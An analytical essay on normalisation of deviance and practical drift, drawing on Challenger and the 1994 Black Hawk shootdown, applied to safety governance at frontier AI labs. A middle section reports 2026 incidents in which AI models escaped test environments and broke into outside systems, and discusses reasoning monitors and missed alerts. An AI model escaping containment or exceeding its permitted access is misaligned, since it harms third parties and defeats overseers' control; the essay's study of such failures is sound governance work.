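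By September, the people following the practice no longer know that they are weakening a safety step, so it is no longer corner-cutting. A newcomer who learns that two or three weeks is fine is following a team norm. An anonymous reporting channel won't help much, because people only report what seems wrong to them.

### The Challenger booster joints

Vaughan developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup.

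Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes an "incremental descent into poor judgment" at NASA. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that no one had broken the rules or taken a risk they understood to be deadly. Many people had believed that managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

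The first warning came in 1977, when a test showed that the joint opened slightly at ignition, although the designers had expected the pressure to close it. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, disagreed about how serious this was, but they accepted the joint as safe to fly after more tests and some small changes.

In November 1981, on the second shuttle flight, hot gas eroded one of the primary O-rings. The design allowed no erosion. The engineers looked for the cause and tried to fix it, and by early 1984 they had also tested how much damage a ring could survive. A ring still sealed after losing more material than any had lost in flight. The experiment was sound and reasonable to run, but the standard had changed from no erosion to erosion below a limit.

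From then on, most flights came back with some damage. The engineers could check the rings only after the boosters returned. Vaughan says in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that they would then "determine what had gone wrong" and "fix it so it didn't happen again." One fix was a heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk.

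Vaughan found that each time, the engineers formally recorded the danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and let the shuttle fly. But they compared each new case with what they had accepted before, rather than with the original design, so the tolerance widened without anyone noticing.

The engineers saw the pattern one flight at a time, so it seemed less alarming to them than it does when the flights are laid out in order. Some boosters came back undamaged, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. A launch in January 1985 gave the clearest sign that cold made the leaks worse, but it followed a record cold spell in Florida that nobody expected to see again soon. By the end of that year, erosion was so common that another case no longer seemed unusual.

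Every launch had to pass four levels of NASA review, from the contractor up to headquarters, which might have caught the problem. But the higher levels relied on analysis from below, and the presentations got shorter on the way up. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, meaning that the way an organisation divides its work can keep people from seeing information that nobody is hiding.

In 1985, after a primary O-ring in a space shuttle booster failed completely and gas reached the backup, the NASA manager responsible for the boosters placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Waivers were a normal part of the procedure. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the senior officials reviewing the shuttle's last flight had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

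The evening before that flight, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching in a teleconference with NASA. They did not want to fly below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature they had experience with. NASA managers replied that gas had also leaked past a ring on a much warmer flight, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after a private discussion. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a firm limit of 53°F softened into a remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

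Columbia Magazine points out that the engineers did not have enough data to win the argument. No shuttle had flown in such cold, so the group's insistence on numbers, which normally protected it from sloppy reasoning, worked against caution that night. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof, in which engineers who had once needed to show that a launch was safe now needed to show that it was unsafe.

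Some people at Thiokol had never become comfortable with the joints. In July 1985, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers that a failure could cost lives. But according to Vaughan, the engineers working on a better joint still went along with launches. The dispute that evening was about the cold, and by then almost nobody was arguing that any damage to the seals was reason enough not to fly.

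### Practical drift between units

The Challenger engineers shared a belief that the joints were safe enough, but practical drift can happen without such a belief, because each unit may change its habits without knowing what the others are doing.

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook notes that investigators found no culprit after almost two years. He attributes the accident partly to *practical drift*, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

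In Snook's explanation, planners write rules for the whole operation with the worst case in mind. On most days the units hardly depend on each other, so many of these rules seem pointless, and each unit adjusts them to suit its own work. The adjustments last because they save time and cause no trouble. When the units later do depend on each other, each one follows its own local practice while assuming that the others still follow the original rules.

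The fighters' job that morning was to check the area for hostile aircraft. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the daily flight order had no detailed information about the helicopters, so the controller on the radar plane didn't pass any on. The fighter pilots didn't know that friendly helicopters were there.

The information was routinely omitted. According to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the task force's staff did not consider the helicopter unit part of the operation and had never set up a procedure for telling the air commanders about its missions. An Army colonel had telephoned the staff's director about this mission the night before.

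The helicopter crews routinely stayed on the radio frequency meant for flights outside the zone, so the fighter pilots could not hear them. This had worked for years because the two groups rarely needed to talk.

Something similar could happen in the invented lab. The evaluation team accepts a three-week-old test because the research team usually makes only small updates before a launch. The research team then starts making larger updates because it believes the evaluation team tests the final version. Each habit is sensible if the other team is doing what people assume. Neither team would find the problem by reviewing its own work more carefully.

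Drift should be easier to spot between teams at one frontier lab than between military units with different commanders. But someone still has to look for it, and the units in Iraq also had ways to ask about each other's practices.

### Telling drift from reasonable risk-taking

After any accident, investigators can pick out the decisions that led to it because they know how it ended. The space shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could have destroyed it, and engineers accepted known problems in many of them. Most of those decisions never led to disaster, and sociologists didn't study them. If accepting a known problem counts as drift whenever an accident follows, the theory can't be proven wrong.

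The theory did pass one rough test. In 2003, seven years after Vaughan's book appeared, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. A second accident is better evidence than another analysis of Challenger, although people again recognised the pattern only afterwards.

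Some risk-taking is also unavoidable. A team that stopped work at every unexpected result would never launch anything, and a good experiment can justify a looser limit. The engineers who found that a damaged O-ring could still seal were right about that. If an AI company reran a test after each small update and kept getting the same answer, it would have a good reason to stop rerunning the test after every small update.

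A run of successes is some evidence of safety, but not much when disasters are rare, so Barkett and colleagues go slightly too far in calling it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights before it would have been about 38% (0.96^24). At a risk of 1 in 100, it would have been about 79% (0.99^24). The record therefore favoured the lower risk over the higher one by only about two to one.

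Even this calculation assumes that conditions stay the same, but Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier shuttle. A frontier lab is in a worse position because it usually builds each new model to be more capable than the last.

An outsider could look for signs of drift before anything goes wrong. One is a limit that the team changed after seeing the result. If the evaluation team decides in January that a test expires after seven days, then extends this to 21 days in September because the test is 21 days old, it is probably basing the decision on the launch date. Another sign is a team that justifies a looser limit by pointing out that the last launch went well, which is much weaker support than new measurements of the model.

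A record in which every revision loosens the limits would also be suspicious, because a team that is learning should get some bad news and tighten the limits in response. A company could give outside reviewers the records from several past launches, without the outcomes, and ask which decisions they would have approved. Their answers would be free of hindsight and would show whether the team accepts things that other competent people wouldn't.

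None of these signs is conclusive. A team might loosen its rules ten times in a row because the original rules really were too strict.

### Missed warnings before the 2026 test incidents

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's account of how its staff responded to early warnings is the most detailed public record of such a failure inside a frontier lab.

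OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an instance of forbidden internet access as early as late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant what the team had seen in May was. They fixed what they had found, and the tests resumed.

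OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on the tests involved in the incident. It already used them on many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The company had validated the test environment beforehand, but the environment had flaws that nobody knew about.

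The company has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a test. This suggests that at least some of those questions had no clear answer in June.

Structural secrecy fits the published account better than normalisation of deviance does, because one group had information that another group needed. Staff saw a warning and the work went on, but the account doesn't document a tolerance that widened from one case to the next. It also doesn't show that the people who saw the activity in May considered it acceptable, or that the on-call staff in June knew about it. The monitoring gap could have come from an assumption that internal tests needed less protection than public products, or it could have been a job that nobody had got round to.

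Hindsight matters here too, and OpenAI seems to have been undecided about whether it should have responded sooner. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote the technical report as saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's shorter summary, published the same day, says they "should have". The developer Simon Willison (2026) is more forgiving and could see how a company might miss odd behaviour by a tiny subset of its agents.

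Others think that people have not been held accountable enough because attention has focused on the models. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that investigations should examine the design of the tests and management's decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that employees chose how to supervise an unreleased model and how quickly to resume work after a partial fix. Whether those decisions were unreasonable depends on what each person knew at the time.

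The Indian Express notes that Anthropic has also faced scrutiny after incidents of this kind. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The instructions didn't match the configuration, much as the tested version didn't match the launched one in the invented case. Normalisation requires people to notice a problem and decide to accept it, so a wrong setting isn't evidence of it.

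### Whether frontier labs are repeating the pattern

Barkett and colleagues argue more broadly that frontier labs have the conditions that preceded earlier disasters. They identify four mechanisms and compare each with current AI practice.

| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | Practice at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger, where a slipping schedule put the burden of proof on cautious engineers | Companies racing each other, and the United States racing China, see safety tests as delays |
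| False assurance from past success | Challenger, where each safe flight made the next approval easier | Companies take good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
| Structural secrecy | The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where operators handled faults informally and warnings did not reach the right people | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach or influence those who decide on a release |
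| Weakening of independent oversight | The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where Boeing's own staff did much of the regulator's safety work | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks |

The last comparison is probably the strongest, because anyone can check it against the published frameworks. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the company's own leaders normally decide whether a model has passed. However, Boeing's regulator gave up some of its independence over decades, whereas AI companies may never have had such oversight. They started with hardly any outside supervision, and recent state laws have added some.

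The evidence for the other three is thinner. Barkett and colleagues rely on published research, company documents and public statements by people who resigned. They did not interview engineers or examine internal records. They cite four works for the claim that the burden of proof has already shifted at AI companies, but three of these appeared between 2014 and 2018, before frontier labs had any safety frameworks. These earlier works give reasons why a race might make companies careless, but they can't show what has happened in release meetings since.

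There is also some evidence against the claim. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad test results. One decision doesn't show how the company usually behaves, but this one isn't what you would expect from the paper's account of production pressure.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They write that the conditions they describe are "consistent with normalization" but that "consistency is not proof", since the same facts would fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them well, and they acknowledge that these cases can't show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation, rail and health care. That could mean the process is universal,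 or that researchers who look for it can nearly always find it.

The physical comparison is also weak. An engineer could measure how much of an O-ring had burned away and compare it with a drawing, but people often disagree about whether an AI model's strange behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. Barkett and colleagues think this makes drift more dangerous, because people can't correct problems they can't see. That may be right, but the disagreement also makes drift harder to establish, because there has to be a standard to drift from.

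Barkett and colleagues also concede that NASA and Boeing did not employ large teams to study how their own organisations might cause a catastrophe, whereas some frontier labs publish a great deal about such risks. They argue that awareness doesn't help if the incentives stay the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

Their most useful suggestion is a test that researchers could carry out now. Changes to a company's safety framework should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, whereas if it is drifting, they should follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive over time. Anthropic's February 2026 revision gives a mixed result, because the company cited both ambiguous tests of its models and the behaviour of rivals. OpenAI's decision to tighten its rules after the July incident looks more like learning. Two revisions are far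 too few to tell which is happening, but the companies have published many versions of their frameworks, and nobody seems to have classified them all this way.

### David Robinson's criticism of trial and error

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI, published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

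Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*, in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems emerge. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as saying "We need to talk about culture", because he thought the problem lay deeper than particular rules.

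NASA's shuttle engineers also learned from each flight afterwards and fixed what had gone wrong. But Robinson's complaint differs from Vaughan's. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots, but that AI agents acting in the world now need far more rigour than systems did even a few months ago. On this view, OpenAI's standards could have stayed the same while the models became more dangerous.

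A team might find that kind of failure even harder to notice than drift, because a comparison with its original rules would show nothing wrong.

OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. The company had shelved Astra that same week, before the public had access to it, which supports its reply. But several of the improvements it listed resemble its response to the July incident, and Robinson could fairly call them another case of fixing things after they break.

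His account is still one person's judgement of a large company, and he had reasons to state it forcefully. He might also have achieved more from inside, though Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he considered this nearly impossible because everything was moving so fast.

Robinson wants frontier labs to have the redundancy of a commercial airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster. The space shuttle's joints had redundancy too, and Geraghty thinks the engineers relaxed their temperature limit partly because they trusted the backup O-ring. Engineers who know that others will also read a test log can relax their standards in the same way.

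## Arrangements that connect team habits to organisation-wide commitments

A company can decide in advance who must do each check, who can stop a launch, and whom an engineer can go to if the team dismisses a safety concern. Other industries have used most of these arrangements for decades, so there is some evidence about when they work and how they fail.

### One safety team or safety work in every team

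OpenAI has tried both a dedicated safety team and safety work spread across other teams, and critics have attacked it for both.

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Salib's *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) recounts that OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team. The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years, but it was still large because computing power is the company's main expense. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power for crucial research, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly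 turned down the team's requests for more computing power.

Salib thinks the best explanation is that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. He doubts that the work had become unnecessary, because in that case both men could have moved to equally well-paid jobs improving the company's models. He may be right, but a pledge like this can also fail without anyone deciding to abandon it. Other teams wanted the same computers for products with launch dates, and the company could keep delaying a share that was spread over four years. OpenAI published no schedule for handing over the computing power, so nobody could tell when it had fallen behind.

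OpenAI set up Preparedness, its team for assessing catastrophic risks, in 2023. At the end of 2025 the company was looking for a new head of preparedness to develop threat models, run capability tests and set risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, but he moved to a narrower subject after about five months (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July.

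OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior people inside existing teams are each responsible for a particular kind of risk. The dispute is mostly about whether this still counts as a Preparedness team.

OpenAI had merged safety with research a few weeks earlier. According to The Next Web, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that safety staff inside research take part in decisions about a model from the start, instead of only checking it before launch. Critics replied that the merger made safety staff less independent. Safety teams now reported to Amelia Glaese, who reported to Chen, according to the newsletter post *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. So Chen was responsible for both the pace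 of research and the safety work that might slow it down.

There are good arguments both for a central safety team and for placing safety staff in product or research teams. Warnings can pile up in a central team that has little contact with the people building the models, and having such a team gives everyone else a reason to think safety is not their job. Some of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed reasoned this way about their ethics specialists. Safety staff in a product or research team will probably notice problems sooner, but they share a manager and a launch date with the people they may need to stop, and there may be no one looking at all the risks together.

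The Next Web proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced its next pause itself or left somebody else to discover it. OpenAI met that standard in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Jain publicly explained why. However, that decision was unrelated to biological risks, so it provides little evidence about whether the person responsible for those risks could delay a launch over an outdated test.

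That person's authority may matter more than their place on the organisation chart. A former employee told Obsolete that at one point only one person in a safety-focused role at OpenAI "was empowered at all" (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). If so, the company had safety teams, but they could not do much.

### Security champions

Software companies have a similar problem with security, because a few specialists cannot follow the work of hundreds of developers. Many companies therefore appoint *security champions*, developers who stay in their team and do some of its security work. A champion might review risky changes, remind colleagues of company rules and take difficult questions to the specialists.

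A champion connects an organisation-wide commitment to a team norm. Bappy and colleagues studied developers who had invented useful precautions that their organisations did nothing to spread. A champion could show those precautions to the rest of the team, and tell the specialists when a company rule doesn't fit the team's work.

The evidence that champions make software safer is limited. The Building Security In Maturity Model, a long-running survey of company security programmes, has repeatedly found champions in most of the highest-scoring companies and few of the lowest-scoring ones. But the score is the number of security activities a company carries out, and having champions is one of them. A company with money to spend on security may also carry out all of these activities, whether or not champions make its software safer.

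In a more detailed 2021 study by Anwesh Tuladhar and colleagues, a doctoral student worked as a software engineer at one company for eight months and watched the development team adopt more secure practices. The researchers thought this happened because engineers saw how general security knowledge applied to the product they were building. Colleagues who already cared about security could help by working through code with the others. The study covered only one team, though, and the student, as a member of that team, may have caused some of the change.

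An evaluation team could have a safety champion who checks version numbers before every launch. This would fail if the manager gave the champion no time for it, or if everyone else stopped checking. The champion would also be a colleague and perhaps a friend of whoever ran the test. A specialist outside the team would find it easier to report a version mismatch, but might never see the log that shows it.

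### Named owners and required sign-offs

When a check has a named owner, that person can't leave it to somebody else. The invented lab could add a line to its launch form where one person confirms that the tested model and the launched model are the same. This would take a few minutes. To ignore the mismatch, an engineer would then have to sign a false statement, which most people would find harder than saying nothing.

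Surgeons have tested this kind of formality on a large scale. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals around the world that introduced a 19-item checklist, which surgical teams went through aloud before, during and after an operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. But David Urbach and colleagues found almost no improvement across 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pushed every hospital to adopt a checklist. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could easily have been due to chance.

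The first study had no control group, so it may have exaggerated the benefit. Another plausible explanation is that the eight hospitals trained their staff and wanted the checklist to work, while some of the Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The same could happen at an AI company if someone has to sign a 60-line launch form at midnight and doesn't open the log.

A form also leaves the manager to decide what counts as the same model. A company could limit that discretion with a formal rule, such as one under which a test result expires as soon as anyone trains the model further. In the factories Zohar and Luria studied, teams' safety climates varied a little less where procedures were more detailed. But a rule this strict would require four-day reruns after trivial updates, and people would soon ask for exceptions. NASA's constraint on shuttle launches achieved little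 when the manager who imposed it could waive it six times in a row. It would help if somebody outside the team had to approve each exception and publish a running count within the company.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is probably the strongest case for strict procedures. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. It requires documentary evidence for the materials and work that keep water out of the hull, and it makes people who do not run the construction programme responsible for technical standards and safety checks. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and has lost one since, the Scorpion, in 1968. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, points out that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the Scorpion's overhaul to return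 it to service sooner.

Submarines also improved in other ways after 1963, so SUBSAFE may not be the only reason they became safer. Its task is unusually well defined, because engineers know which parts of a submarine keep the sea out, whereas nobody can write an equally complete list of what keeps an AI model safe.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed stricter sign-offs for its own training runs. The proposal would have several senior leaders review the safety argument for each run and let any one of them veto it, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Mowshowitz lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist among those whose approval is needed. He would like to add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

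Giving more people a veto makes it more likely that somebody will use it, but it could also encourage each of them to rely on the others. Asking every approver to record what they personally checked would reduce this problem. A veto can also affect who gets the job, because a chief executive might appoint a cautious expert as an adviser but prefer someone more agreeable for a post that could block a launch. A perceptive adviser without a veto may then be more useful than an official with a veto who never spots a problem. This is speculative, but it is a reason to have someone other than the chief executive make the appointment.

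Under the same proposals, training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. This is a clever change because, in most of the invented case, the launch goes ahead when nobody responds. However, the rule would not have helped with the alert that OpenAI received on 27 June, since on-call staff saw it and decided the test could continue.

### Reporting lines outside the schedule

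Safety reviewers are in an awkward position if their budget and promotion depend on the manager whose project they are reviewing. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that NASA's safety staff had attended the important meetings during the flight but had hardly questioned the analysis. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work. The board recommended an independent authority to set technical requirements and decide on every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

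NASA set up an independent engineering and safety centre that year and later gave senior engineers outside its programmes more authority over technical standards.

The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was too damaged to return. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but did not appeal, because they also thought the crew could shelter there. Discovery flew safely in July.

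The 2006 decision was a clear improvement on 1986, even though the launch went ahead over the objections of independent safety officials. The officials who approved Challenger's last flight in 1986 did not know about the constraint its managers had been waiving. In 2006 the person making the decision heard the objection from the people best placed to make it, gave his reasons, and would have had to answer for them if he had been wrong.

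OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee has also moved towards independence from management. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included the company's heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security and, according to Obsolete, Sam Altman. Its first task was to evaluate the company's safety processes, so the heads would have been reviewing much of their own work. The committee's later chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not an OpenAI executive. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware had made his oversight a key part of their agreements to let the company restructure. Those agreements would make it harder for a chief executive to abolish Kolter's role than to reorganise a team.

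Frontier labs have also begun to give outside evaluators access to their internal work. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. It also reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Two months later OpenAI named four organisations as evaluators. ITPro reported that they would see internal material such as source code, test data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needed, and could talk to the engineers responsible. One of them, Transluce, would look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

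An evaluator with this access might well notice that a log lists the wrong version, and could judge independently whether the error matters. But evaluators who depend on a lab for money or future access may hesitate to embarrass it, and those who spend a year in its office will probably make friends there. It is too early to know whether they will stay independent.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

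A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Developers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power already have to produce something similar. It requires developers to show that their system is safe, whereas on the evening before Challenger's last flight, engineers were expected to show that the launch was unsafe.

In the invented case, the main claim would be that the model does not help novices make biological weapons. The test result would be the evidence, but the argument would also need to claim that the tested model matches the one the company will launch in every relevant respect. Somebody would have to write that second claim down and defend it. The engineer could then challenge the written claim without accusing a friend of anything.

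OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases alongside the reviews a model must pass to move from research to staff use and then to release.

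The reviewers look for different protections at each stage. During training, when the company knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more people and tools, its behaviour and the controls around it matter more. Reviewing a model before staff use it also fixes a problem that outsiders had criticised. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine AI companies in June, reported that outside testers had finished testing an OpenAI model only after a period of broad use inside the company.

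OpenAI says its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which still leaves it unclear when review is required.

Safety cases can also fail because of how engineers define the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers usually begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. If they draw the boundary too tightly, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they must answer for things they cannot control. They also tend to concentrate on intended use, which works reasonably well for a braking system, but it is harder to say in advance where an AI agent will operate or what strangers will ask of it.

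Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under strong pressure to let development continue, and dangerous models could be approved. Westover was criticising a scheme in which outside auditors could halt development, but the objection seems stronger when most reviewers work for the company.

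This objection is weaker against narrower claims. A company may be unable to prove that its model won't help build a weapon, but it can show which version it tested. Much of the corner-cutting in this field involves narrow claims like the second, so a safety case could be useful even if its overall conclusion remained doubtful.

A safety case also needs a critic. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents called "pre-mortems", in which the writer imagines that a run has gone wrong and explains why. Kroll and colleagues support giving critics a formal role, but they cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't sincere or teammates treated it as an exercise. They think a critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Someone who already doubts the argument would probably be a better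 critic than someone chosen by rota.

### Channels that bypass the team

An engineer whose team doesn't resolve a safety problem can report it to someone else in the company. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies it assessed, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details or had related arrangements, such as an anonymous hotline. The better policies offered several ways to report and covered breaches of the company's safety framework.

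They were much weaker on what happens after someone submits a report. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero for investigation standards and for checking that the reporting system works. An engineer might therefore find it easy to submit a report but not know whether anyone would read it.

The reviewers also concluded that conduct at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not always match policy. They were most critical of Meta, which had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. The index relies mainly on public information and on what companies say about themselves, so a secretive company with no known cases of such conduct could look better than it is. The institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to document.

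Engineers can also report safety concerns outside the company, and California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some of those who do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | The EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks |
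| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Severe, large-scale risks from the company's models |
| What the company must do internally | Large developers must offer an anonymous channel, update the person who reported every month, and brief directors every quarter | Tell staff about the whistleblower policy every year, and make sure that they use the channels and that someone acts on reports |

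The engineer in the invented case would probably count as a protected employee under SB 53, because the team's job is to evaluate dangerous abilities. It is less clear whether the act would protect a report about the outdated test, because the engineer has no evidence of a specific and substantial danger. But the act also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so launching without a test that the framework requires could violate the act. If the framework lets the company decide whether an old test still counts, a lawyer could argue either way.

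A product engineer who saw the log might not be covered by SB 53. California's older whistleblower law could still protect them, because it covers employees in general who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. But someone deciding on Tuesday night whether to speak up is unlikely to know which statute applies.

These channels are also slow. A monthly update is useful for a long-running problem, such as a team that always tests old versions, but this launch is on Thursday, so the company needs somebody whom the engineer can reach the same day and who can postpone it. Legal protection may help indirectly, since a manager who knows that an engineer could report the problem has more reason to deal with it.

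The EU code tries to influence a company's daily work more than SB 53 does. Companies that sign it agree to define who oversees systemic risks, who is responsible for managing them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. They also agree to give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, which Leike's team said it lacked.

The code also covers "healthy risk culture", with examples such as leaders who explain the safety framework clearly, staff who can challenge decisions, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Companies can use anonymous surveys to find out whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns. Much of this resembles safety climate and psychological safety, so regulators have in effect started asking companies about ideas that psychologists developed in factories and hospitals.

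Outsiders can't easily tell how seriously companies take these measures. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public summary of how it complies with the code, makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight in the EU. The framework lists employee reports as one way to detect safety incidents, but contains nothing about staff surveys or their results. The company may run surveys privately, but averaging the answers of several thousand employees could hide one team in which nobody dares to question a launch.

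### Bonuses for safe teams

A company that wants to pay teams for being safe has to find something to measure, which is difficult because the easiest way for a team to lower its count of incidents is usually to report fewer of them. When everyone shares the bonus, anyone who honestly reports an incident also costs their colleagues money, which adds a financial motive to the loyalty that already discourages people from exposing a friend's mistake.

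In 1987 D. K. Fox and colleagues described a scheme at two American open-pit mines. Miners earned trading stamps, which they could exchange for goods, if they and the rest of their work group avoided injuries that made someone miss work. They also earned stamps for safety suggestions that the company adopted. They lost stamps if someone in the group was injured or if anyone failed to report an accident. Injuries and their costs fell substantially and stayed lower for years. The penalty for not reporting may have discouraged miners from hiding accidents, and serious injuries are difficult to hide anyway.

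In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office looked for research on safety incentives and found six studies. Only two had examined whether such schemes discouraged workers from reporting injuries, and neither found that they did. But several experts told the office that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting.

In a 2013 study, Hester Lipscomb and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 apprentice carpenters. Fewer than half said that workers on their site reported injuries all or most of the time. Reporting was about 50% less common where employers disciplined people for getting injured, but the researchers found little connection between reporting and reward schemes. The findings rely on the carpenters' own accounts, and the worst employers may have used both discipline and rewards.

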